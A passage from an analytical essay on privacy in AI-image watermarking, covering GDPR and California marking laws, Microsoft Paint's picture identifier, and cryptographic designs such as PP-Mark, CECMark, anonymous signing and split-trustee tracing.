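Consent wouldn't be a valid legal basis under the GDPR for Paint's current design. Consent must be informed and users must be free to refuse, but Paint withholds the finished picture if it can't add the mark, and the help pages don't mention the number. However, the GDPR doesn't require consent if another legal basis applies.

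The most likely legal basis is "legitimate interests". The company must have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve it, and check that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. Recovering lost Content Credentials and investigating sexual deepfakes are both plausible purposes, but they justify different records. To recover credentials, Microsoft needs to connect the number to a manifest but doesn't need the user's account. It would have to justify any link to the account separately, for example as a way to investigate abuse.

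Secrecy would weaken Microsoft's case, because the balance depends partly on what users can reasonably expect, and few people expect a drawing program to put a traceable number in their pictures.

The ePrivacy Directive, the law behind Europe's cookie banners, might require consent anyway. It requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. Paint's server sends a GUID, and Paint writes it into a file on the user's computer. European data-protection authorities took a broad view of "storage" in guidelines they finalised in 2024, and the GUID could well fall within it. Microsoft could answer that the user asked for a picture and that the AI Act requires the company to mark it. That argument justifies marking the picture better than it justifies including a unique number, but the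 point is unsettled.

### What users can ask for

If the GUID is personal data, Microsoft has to tell users about it. When a company collects data, such as a prompt, directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to explain the purpose, the legal basis, who receives the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. Microsoft creates the GUID itself, so Article 14 may apply instead, which also requires notice of the categories of data. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Covid certificates, the Court of Justice treated data that an authority had generated itself as falling under Article 14.

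On that reading, Microsoft must tell Paint users that it creates identifiers for their pictures, as well as that it collects prompts and device identifiers. Paint's help pages don't mention the picture identifiers, though Microsoft could provide some of the required information in a general privacy notice.

The GDPR doesn't set a maximum period for keeping a linking record, but the company can keep it only as long as its stated purpose requires. Keeping it briefly to investigate reports of abuse would therefore be much easier to defend than keeping it indefinitely in case the police ask for it.

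The right of access could help settle whether Microsoft has a linking record. A Paint user in the EU can ask for her personal data free of charge, and the company normally has a month to reply. She could copy the GUID from her picture's metadata and ask what Microsoft holds about it. If the company can't connect the number to her, Article 11 doesn't require it to collect extra data just to answer, but she can supply information that helps it make the connection. A reply either way would be more useful than another inspection of Watermarker.dll, but nobody seems to have published such a reply.

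She can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. Microsoft would then have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds to continue. It could delete the linking record, but it couldn't remove the number from copies that other people had downloaded.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of marking laws think the laws standardise a short, limited disclosure. In Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, Josh Becker, the California senator behind SB 942, compares the disclosure to a "nutrition list". A food label lists the ingredients without naming the buyer. If the law specifies what a mark must contain, companies have less reason to invent their own payloads, and outsiders can check marks against the specification.

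Common standards also help the information reach viewers. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Becker explains that platforms are only required to read marks that follow widely adopted standards, so they might ignore a company's proprietary mark. The committee recorded no opposition to the bill in June 2026.

Critics worry that governments could later add identity information to the systems these laws create. Masnick considers this close to inevitable once watermarking is compulsory. WITNESS shares the worry but apparently worked on the EU's Code, according to Techdirt.

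California could make AI-generated images traceable to the people who generated them without redesigning the watermark. Generators already have to include a unique identifier, and large platforms will soon have to read provenance data. The legislature would only need to require AI companies to verify their users and keep a record linking each identifier to an account.

IPTC interprets the EU Code's optional advice on richer provenance information as a reference to metadata from C2PA and CAWG. CAWG's identity extension is what exposes the filmmaker in WITNESS's story. A company could follow the advice without naming anyone, but it would be using standards that are also designed to record people's names.

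People who advise companies on these laws may not have considered that someone could use provenance credentials to trace a government's critics. A lawyer at Marks & Clerk who helps companies follow the AI Act wrote that the assumption had always been that provenance rules were inherently positive. The lawyer learned of the danger from WITNESS's report.

China combines numbered content with verified accounts and logs, which makes it the critics' best example of how these measures can work together. But it required identity checks before content numbers, so its experience doesn't support the prediction that marking leads to identification.

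Less than two months after California's Act took effect, SB 1000 weakened some of its privacy protections and strengthened others. The amendment removed the explicit protection for unique system information that could be associated with a user, and allowed detectors to show personal information with consent. It also placed stricter limits on what companies can do with information from their detectors.

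For now, the EU and California laws are closer to the supporters' description, since neither requires a name or a record linking an image to a person. But the critics are right that there are gaps. California requires a unique identifier without defining it or stopping a company from connecting it to an account, and the EU's Code discourages personal information in metadata but not in pixels. Lawmakers and the Code's drafters could fix much of this by specifying that the identifier refers to a picture, and by limiting who can link it to a person and for how long.

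## Proving origin without tracking people

The marking laws leave companies much choice about how much a watermark reveals. A company can show that its software made a picture without being able to find the person who asked for it. The easiest way is to collect less information. More elaborate methods use cryptography or split knowledge between organisations.

### Collecting less

An origin-only mark protects privacy because no one can use it to identify the person who made a picture, not even the company, a thief with the company's records or a prosecutor with a court order. The company therefore can't use the mark to trace abusers or to recover lost Content Credentials, since recovery requires a separate number for each picture. It would also struggle to comply with California's requirement for a unique identifier.

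A company that needs a number in its watermark can draw one at random and store it with the picture's manifest but not with the customer's account. The number then leads to the picture's history but not to the account. This hides the customer's identity from courts and thieves only if the company keeps no record linking the number to her account and nothing else in the manifest, such as a prompt containing her name, identifies her.

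If the company keeps a linking record, it can delete the record after a few weeks. Older pictures then become untraceable, which protects their makers from later court orders and data breaches but fails victims who report abuse late. Deletion can also destroy the evidence that would clear a customer whose mark someone has forged. *Reject and Report* offers a partial substitute, because its generator ties each watermark to a summary of what the picture shows. If someone copies the mark from a cartoon cat onto a racist poster, the summary no longer matches the picture, and the verifier can report a forgery without the prompt or any stored record. After heavy editing, the verifier may still find the mark but be unable to check whether it matches the picture.

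Companies could also publish a description of the payload, so that users know what they are accepting. A description that covers only the payload could still mislead them. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) point out in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that a watermark with no payload can identify users if the company gives each account its own secret key. To trace a picture, the company runs the detector with every key and picks the one that gives the highest score.

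Researchers tested twelve such watermarks, three of them for images, with up to 16 accounts. Every method traced at least 96% of the outputs to the right account. But with so few accounts and a 1% false positive rate for each key, the result is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a service with millions of customers.

Outsiders without any key could sometimes identify accounts too. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on images watermarked with a method called Tree-Ring, using up to 4,000 from each of 16 accounts. It identified the right account for 91% of new images, compared with about 6% for guessing. But few people publish 4,000 AI images under their own name. The hidden patterns also differed between accounts in shape and size, not just random content, which probably made the accounts easier to tell apart. When all the accounts shared one key, the classifier did little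 better than chance.

A useful public description would therefore include how many customers share a key and how long the company uses it. Changing the keys regularly would stop observers from following an account for long, unless they could get the list connecting old keys to new ones. Aremu and colleagues argue that separate keys add a way to track people even when a company already logs every request. Logs stay with the company, they note, while a watermark stays in the picture, so any agency that obtains the keys can trace pictures it finds elsewhere.

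### The detector dilemma

People who check an image for a watermark on their own phones don't have to reveal which image they are checking. But each phone needs a copy of the decoder, and putting it on millions of phones effectively makes it public.

With a private decoder, the public has to trust one company to report results honestly, and the company can log who checks what. Cao and colleagues note that independent auditors and regulators can't verify the results either. They list public verification that protects privacy as an open problem.

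With a public decoder, anyone can scan another person's posts. An illustrator's client could run her whole portfolio through it to see where she had used AI, even if the marks recorded only each image's origin. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that a stranger could learn which topics someone relies on AI for and use that to target them with phishing or damage their reputation. They also describe an influencer who keeps editing AI-written medical advice and checking it until the detector no longer finds the mark.

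Public decoders also make forgery easier. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) gave a simulated attacker full access to the detectors of six existing watermarks, including TrustMark and the research version of InvisMark. The attacker made every unmarked test picture pass as marked without changing any pixel value by more than 2 on a scale of 255. Forging a TrustMark watermark took fewer than three rounds of adjustment on average.

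The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose whether to publish a specification, distribute software or run an online service, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). An online service must delete uploads, which protects readers from later leaks and court orders, but readers can't confirm that the company follows this rule. Limiting the number of checks would slow down both scanning and edit-testing, but it would also slow down a newsroom with thousands of pictures to verify.

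A company could ease the dilemma by adding two origin-only marks, publishing the decoder for one and keeping the other secret. People could then check the public mark privately, and an attacker who removed it might leave the second mark intact. The public mark would still expose people to scanning.

### Limiting what a detector can read

Huang and colleagues try to prevent scanning by issuing detection keys that work only on certain topics. A medical journal might receive a key that finds AI-written text about medicine but can't be used to check a doctor's posts on politics.

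The language model first writes a draft, and a classifier assigns it a topic. The software uses the company's master key to turn that topic into a secret value, then uses the value to produce a string of bits that looks random. The model writes the text again, using this string in place of its usual random choices, and the user receives the second version. To check a text, the journal's software classifies it, recovers an approximate copy of the random choices and tests whether they fit the secret value for that topic. The journal can compute this value only for the topics its key covers.

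Huang and colleagues prove that someone with a key for medical text can't use it to tell marked from unmarked text on other topics, or to remove those marks with small edits. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard and that the model has enough room for random choices as it writes. It also assumes that the classifier assigns the same topic to the draft, the final text and lightly edited copies, which an ordinary classifier may not do.

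The prototype marked text from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, not images. With five topics, a key for the right topic detected the mark in 86% to 98% of the marked texts, but keys for the wrong topics also detected a mark in 14% to 33%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the prototype's high false positive rate, so the wrong-topic detections may not reveal much about the texts. A detector that errs this often is not strong enough evidence to accuse a writer. Marking also increased the time to generate a 400-token text (a token is a word or part of one) from 5.6 to 10.5 seconds, and a 600-token text from 5.8 to 16.4 seconds.

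Even a perfect version would restrict detection by topic, not by person. An editor with the medical key could scan everything one doctor had written about medicine. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't try to prevent this kind of misuse. The company also keeps the master key, which works on everything.

### Letting anyone verify a picture

PP-Mark takes the opposite approach and makes verification public, while trying to stop people from using the published information to forge marks. It works with image models that start from random noise. Before generating a picture, the company computes two values with a hash function $H$, whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. Leaving out some fixed labels, they are

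$$c=H(\text{prompt},\ \text{model},\ \text{seed},\ \text{image size}),\qquad b=H(c,\ k),$$

where the seed is the number that sets the random noise and $k$ is the company's secret key. The value $b$ determines a pattern of upward and downward shifts in the noise. The company publishes $b$ and $c$ in the picture's metadata but keeps $k$ secret.

For a quick check, a reader's computer runs the generation process backwards to estimate the original noise, then compares 1,000 positions with the pattern expected from $b$. This took 0.72 seconds in Ko and Kim's tests. The quick check tolerates ordinary edits fairly well. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, it found the mark in 94% of heavily compressed pictures and 87% of cropped ones.

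For stronger evidence, the company issues a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the proof shows that the company made $b$ with a valid key and that the noise it recorded for the picture follows the pattern, but it doesn't reveal the key. To save time, it examines only 32 of the 1,000 positions. If a forger got 125 positions wrong, the chance that the proof would miss all of them is

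$$\binom{875}{32}\bigg/\binom{1000}{32}\approx 0.013,$$

provided the forger had fixed the picture and the pattern before learning which positions the proof would examine. The guarantee is much weaker against a forger who gets only a few positions wrong. It also assumes that the hash function and the proof system are secure and that the company's key hasn't leaked.

The attacker who beat the six other watermarks got forgeries past PP-Mark's quick check in 76% of attempts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11% with a larger model, SDXL. The full check rejected every forgery. It also rejects genuine copies if even one pixel has changed, so it suits an original file submitted to a court better than a picture from a group chat.

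Ko and Kim project that a receipt would take about 17 seconds to issue. Each receipt is 2.81 megabytes, often larger than the picture itself. Google marks at least half a billion images and videos every day. Issuing a receipt for each would require at least 98,000 processors running around the clock, if each receipt occupied one processor for 17 seconds. Issuing receipts only on request would take far less computing, and Ko and Kim consider the present overhead tolerable for that.

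Readers can check a picture without using the company's checking service or revealing to it which picture they have. But even the quick check requires $b$, which comes from the metadata, and a screenshot discards the metadata. Readers also need a reliable way to learn which values of $b$ belong to the company, or a forger could supply his own.

PP-Mark may also expose the person who made the picture. Since $b$ depends on the prompt and the seed, it works much like a public request identifier. Outsiders can't use it to connect two pictures, but the company could keep a record linking it to an account. The value $c$ involves no secret key, so if the service used short seeds, someone who suspected a user had typed a particular prompt could confirm it by trying seeds until the result matched. Ko and Kim acknowledge that stronger verification tools could make pictures more traceable, which may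 be undesirable where people need anonymity.

### Hiding the payload from strangers

If a watermark carries a user identifier, encryption can stop strangers from reading it. But with ordinary encryption, one damaged bit can ruin the whole message, and the error correction that repairs damage tends to create patterns that reveal information. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines encryption and error correction in CECMark, a watermarking method for images.

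For each picture, the software generates a new 64-bit random number, called a nonce. It adds error correction to the payload, then scrambles the result with a mask computed from the nonce and a 256-bit secret key. It hides the nonce and the scrambled payload in the noise the image model starts from. Someone with the key can recover the nonce, recompute the mask and read the payload.

The same account number therefore leaves a different pattern in every picture. In Gaussian Shading, an earlier method, identical payloads leave identical patterns, so an outsider who recovers them could link all the pictures from one account. With CECMark, the outsider would need the key or a way to break ChaCha20, a widely used cipher. Two pictures could also be linked if they shared a nonce by chance, but this would be very rare.

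Wang and colleagues tested a 256-bit payload against 56 kinds and strengths of edit. CECMark recovered every bit in 80% to 83% of cases, while Gaussian Shading did so in 50%. The extra computing time was negligible compared with the time needed to generate an image.

Encrypting the payload is the most practical of the three cryptographic proposals, but it protects users only from outsiders. The company can still read the payload, as can any thief or government that obtains the key. Encryption also makes covert identifiers harder to discover, because researchers who compared pictures from two accounts would find no repeated pattern. A company that encrypts its payloads should therefore let an independent auditor confirm what they contain.

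### Signing without a name

Photographers and human rights groups often want to prove where a picture came from without identifying themselves. A Content Credentials signature normally depends on a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches for the signer. The issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued. Paquin compares four ways to reduce what the signature reveals.

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to one signer? | Can the issuer identify the signer? | Does the current C2PA standard support it? |
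|---|---|---|---|
| The signer makes her own certificate and reuses it | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures, which reveal only chosen facts | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof added after ordinary signing | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants one lasting pseudonym, but it can't prove that she works for a news agency. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for each picture. This stops viewers from grouping someone's photographs, but it doesn't stop the issuer from tracing each one.

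With a zero-knowledge proof, the photographer signs her picture in the usual way. Software then replaces the identifying parts of the signature with a proof that someone with a valid certificate from a trusted issuer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Viewers learn that she belongs to the agency's network, but the agency can't identify her, even under a court order. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of BBS signatures, but software that follows the current standard can't check the anonymised file.

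As with a tool signature, the protection is weak if only a few members of the group could have taken the picture. The agency also can't identify a member who signs a fake. Anonymous signing won't protect a photographer who edits the picture with an AI tool that adds her user identifier to the pixels.

Similar proofs can blur other metadata. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) shows how a photographer could prove she took a picture within a certain distance of a public landmark without giving the coordinates. A two-kilometre radius would hide her in a city but perhaps not in a desert. The same technique can show that a manifest recovered through a watermark belongs to a picture that looks similar to the one being checked, which makes it harder to give a different picture someone else's manifest by copying the watermark.

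### Recovering a name only under conditions

Complete anonymity protects dissidents, but it protects men who make sexual images of their colleagues just as well. Some designs therefore allow the user to be identified, but only if several parties cooperate.

Suppose a company wants to seal the account number $A$ behind a picture. It draws a random string of bits $R$ of the same length, gives $R$ to an independent trustee, stores $A\oplus R$ ($A$ with its bits flipped wherever $R$ has a one) and deletes its link between $A$ and the picture. Each string looks random by itself, but together they reveal $A$. More advanced versions let any three of five trustees recover the number, so one trustee can refuse or lose its share without blocking a lawful request. The weakness is that the company knew the account when the customer made the picture, and outsiders can't confirm that it deleted the link.

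China has built a system that avoids this by never giving the name to the company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system covers AI agents, not images, and two of the paper's four researchers work for bodies that help run it. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and issues a code that contains no name. The State Information Center, a separate agency, links the code to the person's agent. To trace an agent, a legal authority must order the Center to hand over the code and then order the ministry to identify the person it was issued to.

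An image service could accept logins from a similar system and put a request identifier in each picture. It would never learn its customers' names, so neither a hacker nor a dishonest employee could take them from its records. The service might still recognise people from their payment details or prompts, and it could still link all the pictures made with one login.

Critics object that a government can compel access through any such route and later widen the list of reasons for using it. Security researchers have made this argument against access to encrypted messages for decades. They also warn that such systems create a valuable target for thieves and add complexity that causes security failures. He and colleagues have a good answer to the concern about theft, since breaking into one agency gives a thief only half of what is needed. They claim only a partial answer on complexity, and concede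 that the design does nothing to stop one tracing system from becoming a precedent for others.

The researchers also acknowledge the Chinese design's limits. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and no technical control blocks an improper order. The system doesn't notify the person traced. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The researchers also expect a black market in verified accounts, so a lawful trace might lead to someone who sold their identity for a small payment.

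Their defence is that a system in which nobody can ever be traced provides "immunity" instead of accountability. They add that no major jurisdiction allows fully anonymous banking or contracts at scale. This argument is reasonable for software that moves money but much weaker for pictures, because most pictures create no debt or contract, and people have long published cartoons and leaflets without registering their names.

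He and colleagues accept that a cryptographic split among several trustees would resist abuse better than two government agencies do. It would still fail if one state could compel enough of the trustees. Placing them in different countries would make that harder, but a woman trying to stop sexual deepfakes of herself might then wait months for foreign courts to act. Splitting the power to identify people works well against thieves, curious employees and casual police requests, but the critics are right that it doesn't protect against a determined government that controls all the parties.

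### One picture under three designs

An AI-generated picture of a school that collapsed in an earthquake might have been made by a swindler to collect money for a fake charity, or by a protester to accuse the government of ignoring building rules. The watermark would be the same in either case. If the AI company's public checker reports only the picture's origin, and the company keeps no prompts, images or image fingerprints, the watermark is the only way to trace the picture to an account.

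| | Origin-only mark | Request identifier, 30-day linking record | Permanent user identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Journalist** | The company's AI made or edited the picture | The same | The same |
| **Fraud victim** | Which company to contact, but it can't find the account | The company can find and suspend the account for 30 days | The company can find and suspend the account at any time |
| **Court** | No account | The account, if the order arrives within 30 days | The account at any time, and a way to recognise its other pictures |
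| **Hostile state** | Nothing about who made it | The account, if the state can compel the company within 30 days | The account at any time, and every other picture from it that the state can find |

The journalist wants to know whether the picture is a genuine photograph. She can learn from the origin-only mark that AI made or edited it, but none of the three marks shows whether it began as a real photograph. A number would help her only if she wanted to show that two altered copies came from the same original. If the company opened its decoder to the public, anyone could also use a permanent user identifier to connect the picture to others from the same account.

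The fraud victim has the most to gain from an identifier, provided the swindler made the picture himself rather than copying it. But the 30-day limit could easily stop her from using it. If she notices the fraud on day 20 and the police need three weeks to get a court order, the company will have deleted the record before the order arrives. The company could fix this by keeping that one record when she complains and releasing it only if a court agrees, while still deleting the others on schedule.

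A hostile state could also send a freeze request, or pass a law requiring the company to keep its records for ten years. Neither would bring back records the company had already deleted, so the protester would be safe if she had made her picture more than 30 days earlier. If the company had used permanent user identifiers, the same government could trace pictures she had posted years before it came to power.
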